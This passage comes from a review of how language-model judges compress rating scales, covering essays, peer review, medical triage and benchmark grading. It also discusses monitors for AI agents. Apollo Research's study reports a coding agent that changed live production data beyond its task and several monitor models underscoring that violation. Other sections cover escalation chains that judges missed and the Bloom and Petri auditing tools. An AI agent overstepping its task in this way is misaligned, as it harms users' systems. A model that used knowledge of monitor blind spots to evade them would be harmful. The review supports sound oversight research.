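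On set 1, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the median judge wrongly failed 66% of all essays, counting a fail as wrong if rater 2 had passed the essay. Rater 1 wrongly failed 4%.

Sunkavalli limited each judge's response to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to reason before giving a score. Judges that can reason first might score differently.

### Newer judges on English learners' essays

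*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three language models that could reason, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in September 2026. It also tested two versions of Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only probabilities. One of the datasets contained 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary.

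The slopes of the five judges' scores against the human scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The slope of one human rater's scores against the other's was 0.50, so the judge with the highest slope seems to compress the scale only slightly more than a person does.

But as the paper points out, judges and human raters are compared against different references. A judge's reference is the rounded average of two ratings, which is less noisy than the single rating used for a human rater.

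If the raters' errors are independent and similar in size, noise is about half the variance in a single rating and a third of the variance in an average of two. So, leaving aside the rounding, a judge that doesn't compress the scale would have a slope of about 0.67. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 corrects for this noise and gives slopes of about 0.44 to 0.66. This is close to the rough estimate for the Brazilian essays, even though the essays, judges and rubric were all different.

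These judges also scored the essays too low, by an average of 0.8 to 1.3 points on the five-point scale. Humans gave a 4 or 5 in 36% of their ratings, while no judge did so in more than about 4%. For traits that humans scored at 3, 4 or 5, the standard version of Jev most often gave a 2.

The judges' scores were too low as well as too close together. Individual human raters gave the lowest score in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, while the judges gave it between 30 and 376 times in about half as many ratings. The judges therefore weren't simply avoiding the ends of the scale.

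Correcting the offset can make such a judge look as good as a person. When the researchers added one point to all of Jev's scores, the share that exactly matched the human scores rose from 13% to 50%, close to the human raters' own figure of 51%. But the judge still compressed the scale about as much as before.

One possible reason for the offset is that the raters and the judges applied different standards. The raters had trained on essays by English learners and may have scored each essay relative to other learners' essays. The judges' rubric described the top level as "native-like facility", and they may have applied that description literally.

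The same study compared the judges' scores with human ratings of how engaging chatbot replies were in two datasets. The judges used identical wording for both, but they scored 0.7 to 1.0 points too low on one dataset and at most 0.3 points too low on the other. After looking at these errors, the researchers suggested that the offset can depend on what the raters were used to seeing, as well as on the judge and the rubric. They didn't test this explanation by changing the rubric.

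### Peer review by people and by GPT-4o

Peer review is well suited to studying compression because each paper usually gets three or four reviews. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of the paper's quality, then compared the remaining human reviews with AI-assisted ones. They counted a review as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of the text.

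ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so its reviews can be compared across the full range of quality. For papers that the held-out reviewer rated 3 or lower out of 10, ratings in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human reviews. The gap shrank as quality rose and was close to zero for good papers, so the compression was mild and one-sided.

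Reviews written entirely by AI were much worse, with close to complete compression of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review samples of a few hundred papers from each conference, with no instruction to be lenient or harsh. On the ICLR papers, its ratings were almost all between 6 and 7, whatever the held-out reviewer thought of the paper, so they gave the conference almost no information about whether a paper was good. Its ratings of papers written without AI help were 1.6 points above the human ratings on average, but only 0.7 points above them for a sample of accepted papers.

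It isn't clear why people using AI did so much better. They may have corrected the model's rating, or chosen the rating themselves and used the model only to write up their comments. In the second case, we can learn little about the model's judgement from the AI-assisted reviews. Reviewers also decided whether to use AI, so lenient reviewers may have been more likely to use it.

GPT-4o's leniency also depended on its task. When the researchers gave it all the human reviews of each paper and asked for a final decision, it accepted 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107.

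### Do newer models review papers better?

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because its training data may have included the original reviews.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (*When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, 2025) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They asked the model whether it had seen each paper before and discarded the reviews where it answered yes. This safeguard is weak because models often can't report what was in their training data. But a model that had memorized the human reviews should match them more easily, so this problem would probably hide compression rather than create it.

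GPT-5-mini still compressed the scale. For ICLR papers with an average human rating of 3.5, its ratings averaged about 6.0, which was 2.5 points too high. For papers with an average human rating of 7.5, its ratings averaged about 7.2, which was 0.3 points too low. The model's average rose by only about 0.3 points for each one-point rise in the human average.

The researchers grouped the papers by the same human ratings they used to check the model, so noise in those ratings exaggerates the compression. But each average covers three to five reviews, which removes much of the noise. Even if half the variance in these averages were noise, the real slope would be only about 0.6.

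Compression and leniency together would make these ratings useless for rejecting papers. Zhu and colleagues set a threshold of 5, a human rating that at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had reached. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, GPT-5-mini rated only 21 below 5.

GPT-5-mini is a small model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so this result doesn't show how well the best current models would review papers.

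### Bunching in the middle and near the top

Which work is scored least accurately depends on where the compressed scores bunch. Bunching in the middle affects the best and worst work about equally, while bunching near the top, as in the translation scores described earlier, mainly inflates the scores of bad work. The English learners' essay scores bunched low, so the strongest writers were underrated the most.

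A small change in the instructions can shift where a judge's ratings cluster. Zhu and colleagues tried three prompts for GPT-5-mini. The first gave only the reviewing instructions. The second added, for each possible rating, a reference paper that human reviewers had unanimously given that rating. The third told the model to be a tough evaluator.

| Rating | Instructions only | With reference papers | Told to be tough |
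|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Average | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Telling the model to be tough brought its average rating close to the human average of 5.7, but mostly by moving the cluster of ratings from 8 to 6. The average alone doesn't show that the ratings were still bunched together. The reference papers corrected less of the leniency but spread the ratings out more. The model didn't give a meaningful share of 1s or 10s under any of the prompts, although ICLR's scale includes both.

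Language models that grade essays can give scores that cluster near the middle even without a special prompt. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had small open models grade 48 sample essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Separate copies of a model scored traits such as organisation and grammar from 0 to 6. Gemma 3 12B's scores clustered near the middle, while the human scores covered the full range.

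This is weak evidence about ordinary essays. The test's publisher released the essays with commentary to explain its scoring, so they probably include more very good and very bad examples than a normal class would produce. Yet the same system's overall scores had an agreement of 0.81 with the human scores (1 is perfect), which Jordan and colleagues describe as near-perfect. As the earlier examples showed, a sample with many extreme cases can inflate such statistics.

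Older models often bunch their scores near the top of the scale when they rate chatbot replies. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 open models to rate replies to 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset. Each prompt had a preferred reply and a rejected one, and the models rated each reply on its own. Two of the largest models gave even the rejected replies an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

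High averages alone don't prove that the judges were too generous, because a rejected reply may have lost narrowly to an excellent one. The ties are stronger evidence. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both replies the same score about 43% of the time, and another model did so 69% of the time. The scores therefore didn't reflect many of the differences that led to the preferences.

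A developer can't assume that a judge's scores will be too high. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the four main judges scored another set of chatbot replies between 0.26 and 0.48 points below the human raters on a five-point scale. These judges were newer and had a detailed rubric, and the study can't show which difference made them harsher.

Scores can also bunch near the top because most of the work is good. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave the top score on a 0–5 scale to 78.9% of the answers it judged. But more than half of those answers were to maths, science and coding problems, where a correct answer may deserve full marks. The model was also grading its own answers. Without human scores for the same work, we can't tell how much of the bunching is compression.

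### Does the choice of scale matter?

Judges can give the same work different scores when only the scale changes. Kim and colleagues kept the answers and criteria the same, tried thirteen scoring ranges, and converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. For a set of difficult, mostly open-ended requests, GPT-5-mini's average score was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale, 93.3 with a 0–10 scale, and 88.3 with a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. On a set of writing tasks, replacing the 0–5 scale with another moved an average of 21% of scores by more than ten points.

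Part of the reason is that the model tends to give certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers, although many of these would have received full marks on an ordinary scale. A score of 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. Nobody would choose this range in practice, but it shows that a scale with an unusual maximum can lower the scores of the best work even if the judge's assessment of that work hasn't changed.

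Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scoring range. Kim and colleagues compared a 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48 on answers to maths and science questions. The change moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores and 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's by more than ten points. But size isn't a reliable guide, because among three Qwen3 models, the smallest was the least affected.

The results above don't show which scale is best, because they include no human scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that 12 people and six language models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All the raters could use fractions, so the shorter scales weren't necessarily coarser. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

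These differences are small for 150 items, and the best scale varied by task. The 0–10 scale, for example, had the highest agreement for answers to open-ended questions. The agreement measure also falls when the judges' scores are offset or have a different spread, so it can't show whether the 0–5 scale reduced compression. Li and colleagues' results are therefore some reason to try a 0–5 scale first, but not to expect it to fix scores at the extremes.

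When a judge can give only whole numbers, a longer scale helps it separate similar pieces of work, though it also adds some noise. In a study by Girrbach and colleagues, moving from a 1–5 to a 1–10 scale cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ties from about 43% to 27%. The share of pairs it ranked in the same order as GPT-4 rose by 11 percentage points, and the share it ranked in the opposite order rose by 4. GPT-4's preferences don't always match people's.

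### How general is the compression?

Most of these judges compressed the scale, but results were most mixed in the best-controlled test, Sunkavalli's two-rater check, which found compression on only two of four essay sets. The other studies either lack a second rating or don't use it this way, and estimates of their real slopes, roughly 0.45 to 0.65 for essays, depend on assumptions about how noisy the human scores are. The evidence for compression is stronger for AI models that review papers on their own, because GPT-4o's ratings barely changed with quality even when a held-out review was the measure of quality.

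It is reasonable to assume that an unchecked judge's scores will show about half to two-thirds of the real difference in quality between strong and weak writing. This assumption could be badly wrong for a particular task, as it would have been for the long narrative essays. It also doesn't predict whether a judge will score too high or too low overall. GPT-5-mini was too generous to papers, while the newer judges were too harsh on learners' essays.

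All these studies measure compression relative to human scores. If human reviewers exaggerate, giving a 1 to a paper that is merely poor, an accurate judge will seem to compress the scale. This is less of a concern for essays scored by trained raters using a detailed rubric than for peer review, where each reviewer may interpret the scale differently.

None of the studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are recent, but they come from their developers' cheaper ranges. The study that tested them also tried more expensive models, which still scored lower than the human raters on most of its datasets, but it reports slopes only for the cheaper ones. Researchers could test whether better judges compress less by running the strongest models on Sunkavalli's four English essay sets, which already have two human ratings for each essay. They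 could also let the models reason before scoring, which the original audit did not.

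## Are the most dangerous cases rated too low?

A writer loses some marks when a judge scores a strong essay too low, but when a judge monitoring AI agents scores a serious incident too low, the incident may go unreviewed. The judge may have failed to detect what happened, or it may have detected it and still scored it too low. Judges also score some harmless cases too high, so an average can hide the low scores on serious incidents.

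All of these failures appear in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo, which builds monitors for AI agents, had 16 language models rate failures in 2,904 sessions of AI coding agents, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). In one session, a user asked the agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2, because the fix had worked and the harm seemed trivial. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and three other models a 7. Four of these seven judges would not have triggered an alarm set at 7, even though they had identified the violation.

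Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, mostly failed to flag violations, while GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much. For example, when an agent saved a website token that is public by design, it gave a score of 8, but the reference score was 2.

No single pattern described every judge's bias. Some scored mild failures too high and severe ones too low, while Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently underrated both moderate and severe failures. Even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which underrated violations the least, gave average scores at or below the reference. Extended reasoning before scoring improved the small judges but hardly changed the strongest ones, perhaps because Apollo already required every judge to write a detailed rationale.

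The reference scores came from other language models, which were told what failure Apollo had inserted into each session. The judges didn't have this information, so some of their low scores may come from its absence rather than a tendency to avoid high scores. Apollo's staff agreed with the reference scores in 99 of the 100 sessions they checked by hand.

### Does GPT-5 avoid extreme scores?

The clock-drawing study has far more cases at the ends of its scale than most studies, and its low scores are the worrying ones. GPT-5 scored most of the worst drawings one level too high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have an intrinsic tendency to avoid extreme scores, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

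Researchers compared GPT-5 with a vision model they had trained on scored drawings from the same survey. For each one-point rise in the true score, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.049 points less than the trained model's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). Over the whole scale from 0 to 5, that is a difference of a quarter of a point, or about an eighth of a point at each end. This is too small to explain GPT-5's errors, which averaged at least 0.7 points too high on the worst drawings and almost a full point too low on the best.

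The direction of the errors doesn't separate the two models either, since roughly 60% of each model's errors were toward the centre. GPT-5 had a higher rate of these errors because it made more errors overall. The published error figures imply that it misscored about 57% of the drawings, while the trained model misscored about 42%. GPT-5's higher rate therefore doesn't show that the bounded scale is an incomplete explanation.

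There is better evidence that the bounded scale doesn't fully explain the errors. GPT-5 misscored 65% of the 0s and 78% of the 5s, but only about half of the drawings in between. A judge that erred equally often in both directions would be most accurate at the ends of the scale, where it could err in only one direction.

Besides adding the 30 scored drawings mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues tried removing the clinical wording from the prompt, in case medical language was making the model cautious.

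| Prompt | Average absolute error | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues take the errors that remained as evidence that the tendency doesn't come from the prompt. But accuracy on the 5s ranged from 5% to 52% depending on the prompt, which a fixed tendency to avoid the top score doesn't easily explain. It seems more likely that GPT-5 lacked a clear standard for how good a drawing must be to count as "accurate". The case for a lasting tendency is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where neither change made much difference. Even there, the cause might be the overly strict standard for a 0 discussed earlier.

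GPT-5 made the same kinds of errors on 386 drawings from Thai patients, so the pattern isn't limited to the American survey. But both tests used the same type of rubric, and neither used a second human score to check how much of the compression is noise.

The errors at the ends of the scale wouldn't have changed the screening result. Zhang and colleagues count any score of 3 or below as a sign of cognitive impairment, so a 0 scored as a 1 is still flagged, and a 5 scored as a 4 still isn't. GPT-5 flagged 88% of the drawings that should have been flagged, close to the trained model's 91%. The other language models flagged at least 96%, but they also wrongly flagged most of the healthy drawings, including 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The compression would matter more if a clinic used the score to decide whom to see first or to track a patient's decline.

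### Judging what an AI agent did

In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three judges read plain descriptions of 188 episodes and rated the severity of AI agents' actions. Their ratings were slightly too high on average compared with reference scores from a rule-based program. The scale runs from 0 to 6. An action that can't be undone but affects only the user is a 3, one that reaches another person is a 4, and one that gives someone new access is a 5. A chain of increasingly severe harmful actions is a 6.

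| Judge | Exact agreement | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | +0.30 |

The judges also agreed closely with one another, at 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the excess severity came from their ratings of harmless actions. They sometimes treated an ordinary message to an outsider as part of an attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to rate harmless episodes 2 instead of 0.

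But all three judges scored every level-6 chain, the most severe kind, as a 4. Owiredu-Ashley describes this as a shared blind spot, in which the judges detect the worst single action but not the escalation. The sample contained only three such chains, so these errors lowered each judge's average by just 0.03 points, too little to be noticeable.

The judges may not have been at fault. The paper's example of a level-6 chain is an outside disclosure followed by a deletion. Under the paper's own rules, the disclosure is a 4 and the deletion a 3, so a careful reader could conclude that the chain doesn't escalate. Either way, the judges matched the program on most of the 79 episodes at level 4, so this isn't a general pull toward the middle. They seem to have missed a relation between two steps or read the rule differently.

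### Emergencies that look mild

Emergency triage offers a more direct test, because doctors can say how urgent each case is. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health assistant 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses that were right |
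|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48% |

The assistant rated 33 of 64 emergency responses too low and 83 of 128 home-care responses too high. Its ratings seem to be compressed toward the middle from both ends, a pattern Ramaswamy and colleagues call central-tendency bias.

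However, the four emergencies covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the assistant rated none of 128 responses too low. So the failure seems specific to emergencies where the patient looks fairly stable but could deteriorate quickly.

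The assistant's explanations for the asthma case mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Giving the assistant test results raised its accuracy on home-care cases from 34% to 95% but didn't help with emergencies. The share of emergency responses rated too low went from 47% to 56%, a change that could easily be chance. A least-squares scorer should compress its ratings less when it gets better evidence, but this assistant improved only at the mild end.

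The headline figure also depends on the answer format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on one version of each of the same 60 cases. In the original format, which required the models to choose one of four letters, they rated the four emergencies too low in 17% of responses. When the cases were rewritten as ordinary patient messages, the figure was 21% with a forced letter and 50% with free-text answers.

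All the free-text answers in that 50% recommended same-day care. They counted as too low because the scoring scale had no level between the emergency department and an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is a dangerous error depends on the patient, and many of the answers also included advice on when to seek help sooner. Format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues with a different asthma case. Three models recommended the emergency department in 0% to 24% of their forced-letter answers but in all of their free-text answers. A developer who converts a judge's prose into a number should therefore check the conversion as well as the judge.

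### Psychiatric risk

In psychiatric triage, nearly all the chatbots' errors overstated the urgency, which is the safer direction. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested chatbots on 112 cases at four levels of urgency, including cases of suicidal patients. The chatbots rated the urgency too low in only 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 errors, 763 rated the urgency too high. They were least accurate on cases that needed an assessment within a week, rating only 20% of these correctly.

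This is still a kind of compression, because the chatbots moved milder cases up toward the emergencies. But the upward offset was strong enough that emergencies were still rated correctly, and the harm fell on people with milder problems. A compression slope below 1 therefore doesn't imply that a judge will miss dangerous cases.

The few emergencies that the chatbots underrated resemble the asthma case. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots often recognised severe deterioration but recommended care only within 24 to 48 hours, because the patient showed no active suicidal intent or other classic sign of an emergency. The chatbots gave high confidence ratings in all 23 cases, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would have caught none of them. The test gave the chatbots every relevant fact in one message, but real patients may leave facts out, which could cause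 a chatbot to miss an emergency.

ChatGPT Health also failed in a way that doesn't resemble compression. It can show suicidal users a banner with a crisis line, but whether the banner appeared depended on the wrong facts, which rescaling can't fix. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although those results had no bearing on the risk of suicide. Across the study's wider set of suicidal patients, it appeared less reliably for those who had a method in mind than for one who didn't.

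### Mixed results in other triage studies

Some studies find that severe cases get worse treatment than mild ones, and others find the reverse. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the case too low in 8% of its responses to high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16%, and Grok 4.1 in 22%. For all other cases, the rates were 3%, 6% and 9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a case at the lowest level can't be rated too low. Each model also gave only 50 responses to high-risk cases.

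The symptom assistant in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* rated urgent cases too low less often than nonurgent ones (6.9% of 406 cases versus 18.4% of 305). It still missed its safety target for urgent cases, which required the upper end of the 95% interval for that rate to be below 5%.

People underrate urgency too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses rated 34.5% of children less urgent than a physician did, a higher share than either ChatGPT 4o or Grok 3 underrated. Grok 3 mostly erred in the other direction, rating 36.3% of the children too urgent. An automated judge can therefore underrate some emergencies and still be safer than the people it would replace, so studies should report how often each underrates them.

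### Harmless answers that score as harmful

Judges of harmful text can give their highest scores to answers that contain nothing useful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) compared scores for harmful and harmless answers to the same dangerous requests. Some of the harmless answers only agreed to help and then stopped. With one widely used judging prompt, GPT-4o gave these empty answers an average of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it was instructed to treat them as harmless. Another judging prompt gave them all 5 out of 5, and gave irrelevant answers an average of 4.4, compared with 4.0 for one group of truly harmful answers.

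The empty answers moved to the top of the scale, whereas compression would have moved them toward the middle. The judge seems to have responded to the tone of agreement rather than the content. Stretching the scores wouldn't correct the ranking of some harmless answers above harmful ones. A clearer prompt helped with irrelevant answers, which a third judge scored at only 0.22 out of 1, but empty agreement remained a problem with all the judging prompts. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer judges may do better.

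Content-moderation classifiers, which are trained to detect harmful text, made the more dangerous mistake. LlamaGuard gave one group of harmful answers an average of 0.082 out of 1, nearly the same as completely safe ones. It failed to detect the harm, rather than detecting it and scoring it slightly too low. The hate-speech ratings that Sachdeva and Boudol studied are closer to a compressed scale, because they put the comments in nearly the right order.

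### Do auditing tools get the extremes right?

Some developers use judges to look for bad behaviour in AI models, and one check of such a judge found that it agreed best with human labels at the extremes of the scale. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool that generates test conversations and scores each from 1 to 10 for a behaviour such as sabotage. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and the two sets agreed most consistently on low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10). In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error.

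This matters because Bloom counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 or more. The check supports using that threshold, but it can't rule out compression within the top group, because a transcript that deserves a 10 and gets a 7 still counts as agreement. Agreement is also easier in the top and bottom groups, since a score in the middle group can err in two directions. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and a related model, so a different judge might do worse.

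Petri, a related tool from Anthropic, uses judge scores to choose the most concerning transcripts for people to read. Uniform compression wouldn't affect this choice, but if the judge misses a fact, a serious transcript can fall far down the list, where no one will read it and discover the mistake.

### How few severe cases the tests contain

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, none of which tested whether the judge's severity ratings were accurate. Thirteen of the studies involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three.

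A study can also use a severity scale without validating it. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate harm by AI counsellors from 1 to 5. Two experts reviewed 100 dialogues, but only labelled each one as harmful or not. The judge caught at least 91.5% of the dialogues the experts considered harmful, but that doesn't show whether it would give a 2 to a dialogue that deserved a 5.

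Where researchers do report results at the most severe level, they often have very few cases:

| Source | Cases | At the most severe level | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 597 | 97 | Severe impairment scored as slightly milder |
| Apollo Research | 2,904 | 45 | Differs by judge |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 112 | 28 | Milder cases rated too urgent |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 | 4 | Warning signs noticed but discounted |
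| Owiredu-Ashley | 188 | 3 | Escalation missed, harmless actions scored high |

The paediatric study had 1,505 patients, but none of them were at the most urgent level.

Small samples make favorable results as uncertain as unfavorable ones. A judge that rated all three severe cases in a test correctly could still be underrating up to 63% of such cases, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to about 6% with 45 cases, all rated correctly, and to 1% with about 300. These limits hold only if the cases are independent. The 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health covered only two medical conditions, so they are little evidence of how it would handle others.

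## Are the most capable systems and the best answers rated too low?

Many benchmarks use a judge to pass or fail each answer, and report the share that pass. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is correct 95% of the time will then score 87%, and one that is correct 20% of the time will score 42%. The strong system is therefore rated too low and the weak one too high, even though the judge can only pass or fail each answer.

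Every pass is either a right answer that the judge accepted or a wrong one that it failed to catch. Let T be the system's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The reported accuracy is then, on average,

R = sT + f(1 − T) = f + (s − f)T.

The compression slope is s − f, which is 0.6 here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and shows that reported and true accuracy are equal when T = f ÷ (f + 1 − s), or 75% in this example. The judge underrates every system whose true accuracy is above 75% and overrates every system below it.

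Whether strong systems are rated too low depends on which mistakes the judge makes. If it passed 99% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the crossover would be at 97% accuracy, so a system that is right 95% of the time would score slightly too high. If it never passed a wrong answer but rejected 10% of right ones, it would underrate every system, and the best would lose the most points.

Compression also makes progress at the top look smaller. If a new version of a system halves its failure rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only from 16% to 13%, a reduction of less than a fifth.

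To recover the true accuracy, we can solve the formula for T:

T = (R − f) ÷ (s − f).

For the strong system, this gives (0.87 − 0.30) ÷ 0.6 = 0.95. The developer has to estimate s and f from answers that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six models were biased. When they used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors, the average bias fell close to zero, though the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

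### When the judge's errors depend on the system

If s and f are the same for every system, and the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones, compression can't change how the systems rank. But a judge may find some systems' answers harder to mark. Suppose system A is right 95% of the time, but presents its answers in an unfamiliar way, so the judge passes only 80% of its right answers. System B is right 85% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of its right answers. The judge passes 30% of wrong answers from both. A scores 77.5% and B scores 81%.

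Correcting both scores with B's error rates makes the comparison worse. B's score becomes 85%, which is correct, but A's becomes 79%. A's true lead is 10 points, yet it trails by 3.5 points in the raw scores and by 5.8 after correction. The gap grows because the correction divides every difference by 0.6, including differences that come from the judge.

Fiedler (2026) found a severe real case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, given by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

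| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's slope, s − f, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removes the bias in principle, but dividing by such a small slope makes the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from people's marks for each model and gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative. It identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

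Checking whether the slopes differ is sensible but not enough. On maths questions, Mistral Large's slopes for the two models weren't clearly different, and the true gap was only 0.3 points. Yet the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction put it 8.9 behind. Fiedler picked biology and maths to contrast a bad case with a milder one, so these two cases don't show how often such reversals happen. But anyone comparing two systems should estimate the judge's errors separately for each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets the error rates vary between kinds of output.

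### Judges weaker than the systems they grade

A judge's errors are likely to depend on the system when the system is more capable than the judge. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,181 olympiad-level maths problems. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the problems. Two judges then compared each final answer with a reference answer: GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators had trained for the task.

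The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and set aside the problems with errors in the dataset itself. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. On one problem, the reference answer was a long sum and GPT-5 had simplified it to a short formula. Omni-Judge marked the formula wrong because it looked different.

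A weak judge that always made this kind of mistake would underrate the strongest systems, but the actual results were less uniform. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored three of the models 6.7 to 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and the other two 2.3 to 3.9 points higher. The choice of judge could change the measured gap between two models by up to 16 points. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini also moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place overall.

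A judge can also be worse at assessing improvements it couldn't have made itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), large models compared two answers from a smaller model, one written with the help of user feedback and one without. They correctly preferred the better version 87.7% of the time when they could have improved the answer without the feedback, and 72.2% of the time when they couldn't. If errors are equally common in both directions, judges with these accuracies would credit a system that truly wins 90% of comparisons with winning about 80% in the first case and 68% in the second.

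Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, correcting its scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Another approach is debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model judges stronger ones better when they debate in front of it.

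Automated graders also score tests of specialised knowledge, where underrating a capable system could hide a risk. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of grader on four benchmarks, two of them in biology. A single clear rubric worked best, with an average absolute error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline graders'. But a low average error can occur alongside large errors at the top of the scale, as the earlier example of 100 danger ratings showed.

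### Wrong answer keys

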